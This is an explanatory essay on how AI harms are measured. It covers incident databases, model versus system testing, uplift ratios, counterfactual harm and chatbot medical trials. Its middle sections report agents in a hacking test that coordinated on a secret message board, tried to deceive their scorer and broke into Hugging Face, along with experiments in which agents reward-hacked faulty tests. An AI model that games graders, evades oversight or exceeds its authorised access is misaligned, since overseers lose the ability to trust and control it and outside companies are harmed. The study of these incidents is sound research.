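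The team then recorded which part of a system each measure applied to. Some measures applied to more than one part, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Part examined | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Exchange between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

These shares depend heavily on which principles researchers chose to study. Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, and 87.5% of those assessed the model or its output, which makes sense because an analyst can compare a loan system's approval rates for men and women from its decisions alone. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude of the user, and 96.4% of the trust measures assessed the exchange between user and output.

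Every measure of freedom and autonomy examined the exchange with the user, but there were few of them. Seven of the eleven principles, including freedom and autonomy, together accounted for about a tenth of the 791 measures, and only 49 of the measures for those seven examined the exchange with the user. Fewer than 49 measures were about freedom and autonomy, because the 49 also include measures of dignity and solidarity.

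Studying the exchange doesn't by itself measure what someone is free to do. One measure of influence in the collection is how often users accept an AI's suggestions. A high rate could mean that users have stopped thinking for themselves, or just that the suggestions are good. Other measures rely on users' reports of how much control they feel they have, but someone could feel fully in control of a job application while a filter they don't know about rejects it.

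Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. None discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring. These are serious gaps, though the search ended too early to include most research on today's chatbots. The measures could still be useful. A measure of offensive language may well predict distress, for example, but researchers need to test whether it does.

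### Whom do reported incidents hurt?

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, started instead from 499 incidents involving generative AI, taken from two public databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every technical or human failure that contributed.

Failures in how people used the AI contributed to 301 of the incidents. Failures in development and testing, such as a chatbot inventing facts, contributed to 118, design failures to 112 and failures at release to 9. Malicious use was by far the most common failure, with 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes for scams, pornography or political deception.

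Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, so it is awkward to say that the harm arose "in the interaction". When a fraudster clones an executive's voice, the exchange with the software may go well for both the fraudster and the software's maker, while the victim is someone else who may know nothing about AI. To find this harm, researchers have to look beyond both the system and its user.

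An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite about victims. In 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, the person harmed was usually the one interacting with the system. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. That's plausible, since generative AI makes impersonation easier, but the studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li's team classified them by hand.

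The numbers also involve some guesswork. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had suffered, Li's team assumed the worst case. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, the team coded the decision as wrong and badly hurtful to her, although they didn't know whether the dog would have been better off alive.

Li and colleagues recommend giving priority to non-technical remedies, including public disclosures, careful regulation and *AI literacy*, which means teaching people what AI can and can't do. They mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up. Literacy would probably have helped her, but her kind of mistake, which they call "improper use", contributed to only 23 incidents. Teaching fraudsters more about AI may only make them better at fraud. Li and colleagues also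 recommend technical help, such as tools for tracing and detecting synthetic content, and they recognise that victims who never use the product won't see its safety labels. A count of failures can't settle whether users should bear the blame for misuse.

### One entry, one person or a hundred thousand

Even a perfect list of incidents would be hard to add up, because one entry can describe one person or a large number of users. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 entries concerned one person or a safety test,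 but a few described large numbers of users, including one about a statement from OpenAI.

Neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a count of incidents can rise because journalists report more of them, because more people use the product, or because each use is more likely to cause harm. They propose estimating how many people or conversations are exposed and calculating the harm per exposure. If the number of harmful conversations doubles while the number of relevant conversations triples, the rate of harm falls by a third.

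*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing official frameworks assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss a pattern of minor ones. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. But if it made each of them slightly worse, there might be no single conversation serious enough to report. European financial regulators already address a similar problem by requiring firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause.

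### What none of them records

The largest category of harm in the study by Li and colleagues is "Autonomy", with 178 cases. Almost all of these are impersonation or the loss of rights over someone's work or likeness. The specific harms of "autonomy/agency loss", over-reliance and addiction each appear once in 499 incidents.

The databases would probably miss these harms even if they were common, because a person who slowly loses a skill or comes to depend on a chatbot rarely makes the news. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources and found that over-reliance and loss of human agency made up 7% of the risks in MIT's repository, 2% of the harms in the AI Incident Database and 0.6% of the risks that developers mentioned when documenting their models. Rao and colleagues see the researchers whose work feeds MIT's repository as forward-looking,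 since such harms are slow and hard to trace, but the percentages would look the same if the harms were rare and the researchers were worrying too much.

In the benefits office example, three claimants lost their money when a chatbot replaced the telephone line. CSET's scheme could count that as a financial loss if it met the requirement of a direct link. The nine who needed a relative's help to get paid are harder to classify. Shelby and colleagues have a category for their problem, "loss of agency or control". But having a category doesn't identify the people it applies to, and an incident database would be unlikely to include the nine, because nothing happened that anyone would report.

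None of these schemes records what each person could do before a system arrived and whether they can still do it. CSET's test compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI, but only for a particular harm that someone has already noticed. Because the schemes list only harms, they also leave out the extra people who claimed successfully once the chatbot was there. To find the nine, the office would have to contact all its claimants, including those who had never opened the chatbot, and ask whether they could still claim by themselves.

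## When is it enough to test the system by itself?

Testing the benefits office's chatbot by itself is much cheaper than contacting every claimant. A developer can ask it thousands of questions overnight, before any claimant uses it. This testing is enough for some harms, but people disagree about which ones.

### Can safety be a property of a model?

Before releasing a model, companies usually pay experts to attack it, which they call *red teaming*, and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that these steps can't prevent most misuse, because whether an output is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

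In phishing, a fraudster emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click. An honest manager could send exactly the same words. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and a model that only writes the email has no access to that page. A developer would have to stop a model from writing any emails to be sure that it won't write phishing emails.

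Disinformation works similarly. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the point where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners, for example, block phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

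This argument is strongest when the model does only a small part of the job. But if someone asks an AI agent to write the email, build the fake login page and send the link, the agent has all the information it needs to recognise a fraud. A careful fraudster could split the work between several conversations, though a system that keeps records might still catch him. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator reviewing an account's hundreds of queries has far more evidence than a model assessing one request. So safety can be partly a property of the system even when it isn't a property of the model.

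In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to put safeguards in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful. Models that anyone can download seem to support him. The developer's filters and account records don't come with the download, so the only safeguards left are the ones in the model, and a determined user may be able to train those away.

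The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they accept that red teaming has some uses and that models should refuse some requests. O'Keefe discusses where to put a safeguard, while they mostly discuss where to look to find out whether something is safe. These can be different places. For example, a portable reader might help blind people identify banknotes, even though the notes cause the problem.

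### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers were arguing about how to test a part outside its setting long before chatbots existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who must be able to switch off its autonomous functions before they start work. Developers of general-purpose models mostly practise *upstream* safety, which tests a model without considering any particular use. They might test whether the model could help someone make a bomb, or whether it could evade human control.

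Upstream testers assume that danger comes from ability. That is reasonable for abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, but many are dangerous only in some uses. For example, Google DeepMind tracks whether its models could acquire the resources to run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues note that a model might use this autonomy to cause many kinds of harm, to search for signs of cancer, or to produce pictures of cats.

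Downstream engineers assume that somebody can describe the setting in advance. This is hard even for a part as simple as an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a chatbot. One car-industry standard lets engineers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. But a motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and McDermid and colleagues say from experience that covering every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual design.

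The two approaches also differ greatly in what counts as an acceptable result. Traditional engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. In some tests of AI models, tens of percent of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues say that even this might be acceptable, depending on how people use the model, which upstream tests rarely specify.

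Testing a model by itself might give the engineers who build on it a list of general weaknesses to look for. For example, models often do worse on data that differ from their training data. An engineer who knows this can check whether road signs in France differ enough from those in Germany to make a self-driving car unsafe when it crosses the border. The engineer still has to compare the signs, because the test identifies only the general weakness.

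### Outputs that wrong someone whoever sees them

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, and their main example is AI-generated sexual images of children. Producing such an image of a real child wrongs that child even if only a tester ever sees it. No facts about the user could make the image acceptable, so a tester who finds that a system will produce one can call the system unsafe without studying its users.

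Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed their minds when a reader objected. An adult can consent to a sexual image of herself, and the model can't verify whether she has, so it can refuse all the non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images. They think that is an acceptable restriction, whereas refusing to write any emails would not be. A child can't consent, so the model can refuse sexual images of children without verifying consent.

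Their other exception, reproducing copyrighted text that the model has memorised, seems weaker because the person asking might be the author or have a licence. As with intimate images, a developer could reasonably decide to refuse every such request, but that would be a trade-off, since some of the refused requests would have wronged nobody.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents can also do damage when no user has asked for it and the victim has never dealt with them. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood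 Research, another nonprofit.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test that its makers hadn't noticed. On 8 July one of these agents set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had got the answers and to disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. This led to an attack on 11 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents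 took part, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some of Hugging Face's source code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. It reported the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that they were its own, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts.

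This is a strong case for looking at the system. No experiment on how people use chatbots would have revealed the danger, because nobody was using a chatbot. The event wasn't unique. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three incidents in which models from OpenAI or Anthropic acted against real computer systems without anyone specifically authorising it.

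The intrusion took place during a test of the system by itself, so such tests can reveal this kind of harm and can also cause it. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports a criticism by Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as an agent gains new abilities. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, mentions that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators didn't examine that period, but if OpenAI's account is right, people could have spotted the behaviour two months earlier without studying any users.

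What counts as the system matters a lot, though. According to the security company Elcomsoft, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the refusals that normally stop its model from helping with hacking, so the system involved wasn't the one customers use. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%. Dubach argues that the incident involved an agent system and not only a model, since the agents' tools, permissions and network connections all affected what happened.

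The number of agents mattered as well. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this. METR's account may be incomplete, because its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. They relied largely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

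### Is cheating a property of the agent or of the group?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents affect each other under more controlled conditions. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests for checking its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade the agent to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and required it to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. An honest agent might report the problem, or hand in a correct program even though the faulty test would reject it. A cheating agent might write a program that returned the wrong answer when given that test's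 input.

In many of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, in which a label said whether each program had been accepted. These are some results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
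| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, which is true if "in isolation" means with no record to read. But in most of the experiments the "teammate" was only an entry Vaid had planted in a file, and a tester could do the same with one agent and a suitable file. The cheating therefore looks like a disposition of each agent to cheat when it sees that cheating is acceptable, much as a glass is disposed to break when struck.

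Other results support this. Lone agents sometimes cheated without a teammate's example. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. A team of only such agents would probably not have spread the cheat.

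How far cheating spreads, however, depends on what agents see from each other. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the work was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents cheated after the same three rounds.

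A tester can find an agent's tendency to copy cheats by examining one agent, but needs a group, or a good model of one, to predict how many will end up cheating. Similarly, a tester can show that dry grass is flammable by lighting a single blade, but whether a whole field burns also depends on how close together the blades are and whether someone has cut a firebreak. Finding out what a group of agents can achieve also takes a group or a good model of one, as the intrusion into Hugging Face showed, but none of these tests requires a human subject.

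The experiments leave many questions unanswered. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. And the cheating harmed nobody, because a bad program does damage only if someone uses it.

### How much does the system add to what a person can do?

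Misuse does involve a person, and a test of the system alone can get the danger wrong in either direction. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much more harm someone can do with a model than with the tools they already have. ("Capability" here means the ability to carry out a harmful task, not a real freedom in Sen's sense.) The measure is a ratio:

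U = (performance of a person with AI) ÷ (performance of a person without it)

People in the group without AI can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. If U is 1, the AI adds nothing, and if U is 5, people do five times as well with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. For this they define a second ratio, S, as the joint performance divided by that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

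Some invented scores show why this matters:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does all the work | 20 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Each supplies what the other lacks | 20 | 30 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| The person can't make use of the AI | 20 | 60 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The AI gives an attacker the same help in the first two cases and very little in the third. A tester who looked only at the AI's own scores would think the first and third cases equally dangerous and the second case half as dangerous. Testing the system alone gives the right answer only in the first case, where the person just passes on what the AI produces. That case may become more common as agents complete more of a task themselves.

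The ratio has its own problems, because it doesn't measure how many successes AI adds. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%, U is 5. If it raises the chance from 15% to 60%, U is only 4, even though AI adds 45 successes per hundred attempts rather than four. When people can't do the task at all without AI, U is infinite, however small their chance of success with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the system has made a new kind of attack possible, and recommend the closest scrutiny. That seems sensible as a warning, but an infinite U doesn't measure how much danger there is.

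There is also little evidence so far. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of this kind, most of them about biological or chemical weapons. Four don't give the number of participants and four don't report enough data to calculate U. The ratios in the others range from 0.94 to 2.5, and the newest model among them dates from November 2025. Several found no statistically significant uplift, but a study with only eight or ten people in each group could easily miss a real effect.

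Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that resemble part of the job. An OpenAI study sensibly compared people using a language model with people using the internet, but Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for testing only whether they could find information, when a real attacker would also need a laboratory and materials.

Human trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests. If the predictions were accurate, developers could usually test the system alone and run a new trial only when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. But they would first need a good number of human trials to learn which scores predict uplift.

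### Who decides that a request is harmful?

Many automatic safety tests consist of prompts that someone has labelled harmful or harmless, and the system passes if it refuses the harmful ones. The labels are people's judgments, even though the tests look objective. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer to each of the same 150 prompts, and to rate each prompt from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

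The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A nurse or a suicidal teenager might ask that. The ratings don't show whether the raters pictured different people asking, and so disagreed about missing context, or pictured the same person and disagreed about what people should be allowed to know.

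The ratings still depended more on the content of the prompts than on who was judging. Features such as a mention of crime or harm to children accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits accounted for about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated raters tended to give lower ones.

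Li, Mire and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so their results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. Their example of a 100, a request for help with trafficking children, is unlikely to divide many raters. But for borderline prompts, a developer who labels by majority vote is choosing whose judgment counts, and a different group of raters could change a system's score even if the system stayed the same. The ratings are also people's guesses about harm, because nobody received an answer to any of the prompts.

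### Which harms can a test of the system establish?

Testing the system alone is enough when nothing about the user or the recipient would change the verdict. Sexual images of children meet this condition. So does an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, as long as the test gives it the same tools, permissions and other agents to work with as it would have in use. The test should also take place somewhere the agent can't reach real victims.

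Finding such behaviour is much more informative than not finding it. One image or one break-in proves that the system can do it, but a thousand trials without one may only mean that the testers never supplied the right trigger. For example, someone who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only with an empty record would have thought it fairly honest.

For misuse, testing the system by itself can show that a hazard exists, such as the ability to write working malware. How much harm follows depends on what attackers could already do and how good the defences are. The emails and news summaries that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss may not even look hazardous to a tester.

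Testing a system by itself is least informative about harms that depend on how people respond to its answers, as when someone acts on false medical advice. To establish those harms, researchers need trials with human users.

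## What do we learn by measuring what happens to people?

A trial with human users can show what happened to them, but that isn't enough to show harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache and ends up in hospital might have ended up there anyway. To find out whether the chatbot harmed that person, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

### Worse off than what?

The simplest baseline for measuring harm is how the person was doing before. This works badly when their condition was already changing. For example, a patient with a worsening disease may be sicker after a month of excellent advice. Richens, Beard and Thompson explain in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that the most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

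The account gives odd results when a second cause would have had the same effect without the first. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. By the same reasoning, a scammer who steals a pensioner's savings doesn't harm the pensioner if another scammer would have stolen them an hour later.

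Another problem is that the account counts failures to help as harms. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman's decision harms him. By that standard, a company that decides not to release a useful chatbot harms everyone who would have benefited from it.

Richens and colleagues made the account precise enough for an AI system to use when choosing between actions. Instead of asking what would have happened if nobody had acted, they compare the action with a chosen *default action*, such as giving a placebo. For a list of possible outcomes, the harm is:

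h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

Here *a* is the action, *x* is the circumstances and *y* is what then happened. The default action is *ā*, *y′* is an outcome it might have led to, and *U* is how well off the person is. The harm is the sum, over every possible *y′*, of how much better off the person would have been multiplied by the probability of *y′* given what actually happened. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so that outcomes that would have been worse don't cancel out those that would have been better.

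Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

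The recovery rates are equal, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. Out of every 100 patients, it kills 10 such people and saves 10 more than treatment 1 does. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 for treatment 2. An AI system that only maximises the recovery rate would score the two treatments equally, but doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues. They propose subtracting the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score that the system tries to maximise.

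The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. If it killed only people who were going to die anyway, the expected harm would be 0. If it killed only people who would have recovered, the expected harm would be 0.2. In each case 80 patients recover, so we can't tell the cases apart by counting recoveries and have to know how the treatment works.

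The benefits office faces the same difficulty. Among the 88 claimants outside the group of twelve, successful claims rose from 58 to 66 when the chatbot was introduced. That could mean that eight people gained and nobody lost, or that twenty gained and twelve lost.

### Who chooses the baseline?

Choosing a default action resolves the golf clubs case. If the default is that Robin gets nothing, Batman does no harm by keeping them. Richens and colleagues contrast this with a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for. There the default is to hand over the clubs, so the clerk does harm the customer. In cases like that of the two scammers, Richens and colleagues hold the second scammer's behaviour fixed. He didn't in fact steal anything, so they ask how the pensioner would have fared if neither scammer had stolen anything.

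Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula compares the treatment with itself and gives a harm of zero, although the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a default level of wellbeing. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one.

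Richens and colleagues reply that people who ask what a drug did to a patient usually take "no treatment" as the default, and that with this default the drug does count as harmful under the formula. They also think some harmless actions count as harmful under their critics' definition. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning within sight of two enemy snipers. If his officer tries to rescue him, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, the second will. The officer stays and the soldier dies. Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation allows one to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot. With that fixed, a rescue would have worked, so their definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

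Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage. That freedom makes some disagreements clearer. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because an AI system, though more accurate than humans overall, missed an operable brain tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had handled this patient's case. The hospital might insist that using the system was the best policy and that the death can fairly be compared only with results possible under that policy. They could agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

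### From the chatbot's answer to the patient's

A controlled trial makes the baseline explicit, because the control group shows how people manage without the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues published one in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, called *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots.)

The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK and ten medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

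The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This lets us follow a correct diagnosis from the model to the participant's final answer and see where it gets lost:

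| A relevant condition was... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models averaged 94.9% when tested alone, with the whole scenario given to them in the doctors' words. In conversation they had only what the participant typed, and their success rate fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. The drop from what the model mentioned to what participants finally answered was even larger, at least 31 points in every group.

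Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. Two seem to have trusted the model because it sounded confident.

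The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Two others focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the worst case, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

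The models also contributed to the poor final answers. On average they suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. So participants did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, but most of those suggestions were wrong.

Even the missing information was only partly the participants' fault. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask them questions. When someone with a bad headache doesn't mention a stiff neck and the chatbot doesn't ask about it, either could have prevented the mistake, but only the chatbot could be expected to identify a stiff neck as important.

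### Did the chatbots harm anyone?

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the most striking result of the trial, but it doesn't measure harm. The models could have helped people much more than they did, but most of the fall is more like a missed benefit than a harm, because nobody would have had a perfect doctor's summary to give the model.

The comparison with the control group is closer to a test of harm. People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for participants with a chatbot and 43.0% across all the groups. Guessing would have given 20%. So the chatbots made people worse at identifying what might be wrong, but not measurably worse at deciding whether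 to see a doctor, a decision that probably matters more for their health. The participants were healthy people acting out a story, and someone in real pain might try harder or think less clearly.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 multiple-choice MedQA questions about the relevant conditions, written in the style of medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely unrelated to how well participants did on that scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

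The researchers also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Their answers were also much more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which courses of action real people would get right, and didn't predict at all which conditions real people would identify.

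### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results came out. They acknowledge that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used people who were actually ill. It put a chatbot into the app for Fitbit, Google's fitness tracker, where 13,917 people described their own symptoms. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with little guidance, which left users to decide what to mention. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these worked from the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and the other two made up their own.

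The study tested the chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses against diagnoses that 1,228 of the participants later reported getting from a doctor or other clinician. The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from medical training or from the model. For 517 participants, clinicians also read the conversation and wrote their own lists, and other clinicians judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list was more likely than the clinicians' to include the right diagnosis, but the clinicians had to work from the chatbot's questions and couldn't ask their own.

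This is good evidence that much of the first loss in Bean's trial is fixable, because the same kinds of people give a chatbot better information if it asks for it. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses, not the user's own conclusion. A user could see the right diagnosis listed fourth and still worry about the first. The study therefore doesn't show whether newer chatbots have reduced the second, larger loss. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether anyone ended up better or worse off. And Gemini 2.0 Flash was already an old model by 2026.

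More recent models still don't reliably ask questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four scripted cases in July 2026. Each case began with a vague message and revealed the danger later. In one, a man who was vomiting thought he had food poisoning, and only later mentioned that he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, a combination that can be fatal. None of the three models asked him at first about long-term illness or medication. Across all four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

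When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, early self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of the 9 dangerous plans that patients mentioned, including a plan to sleep off the symptoms. Four scripted cases can't show how often real patients would come to harm, and they leave out patients who stop reading after the first reassuring paragraph.

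The gap between the information a chatbot can provide and what its users get from it has therefore narrowed where designers make the chatbot ask questions, but none of these results shows that the gap has closed.

### Is a failed manipulation a harm?

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that an investment offer ends tonight, and she ignores the message. She is no worse off, so on the counterfactual account the chatbot hasn't harmed her. Many people would still say that it wronged her.

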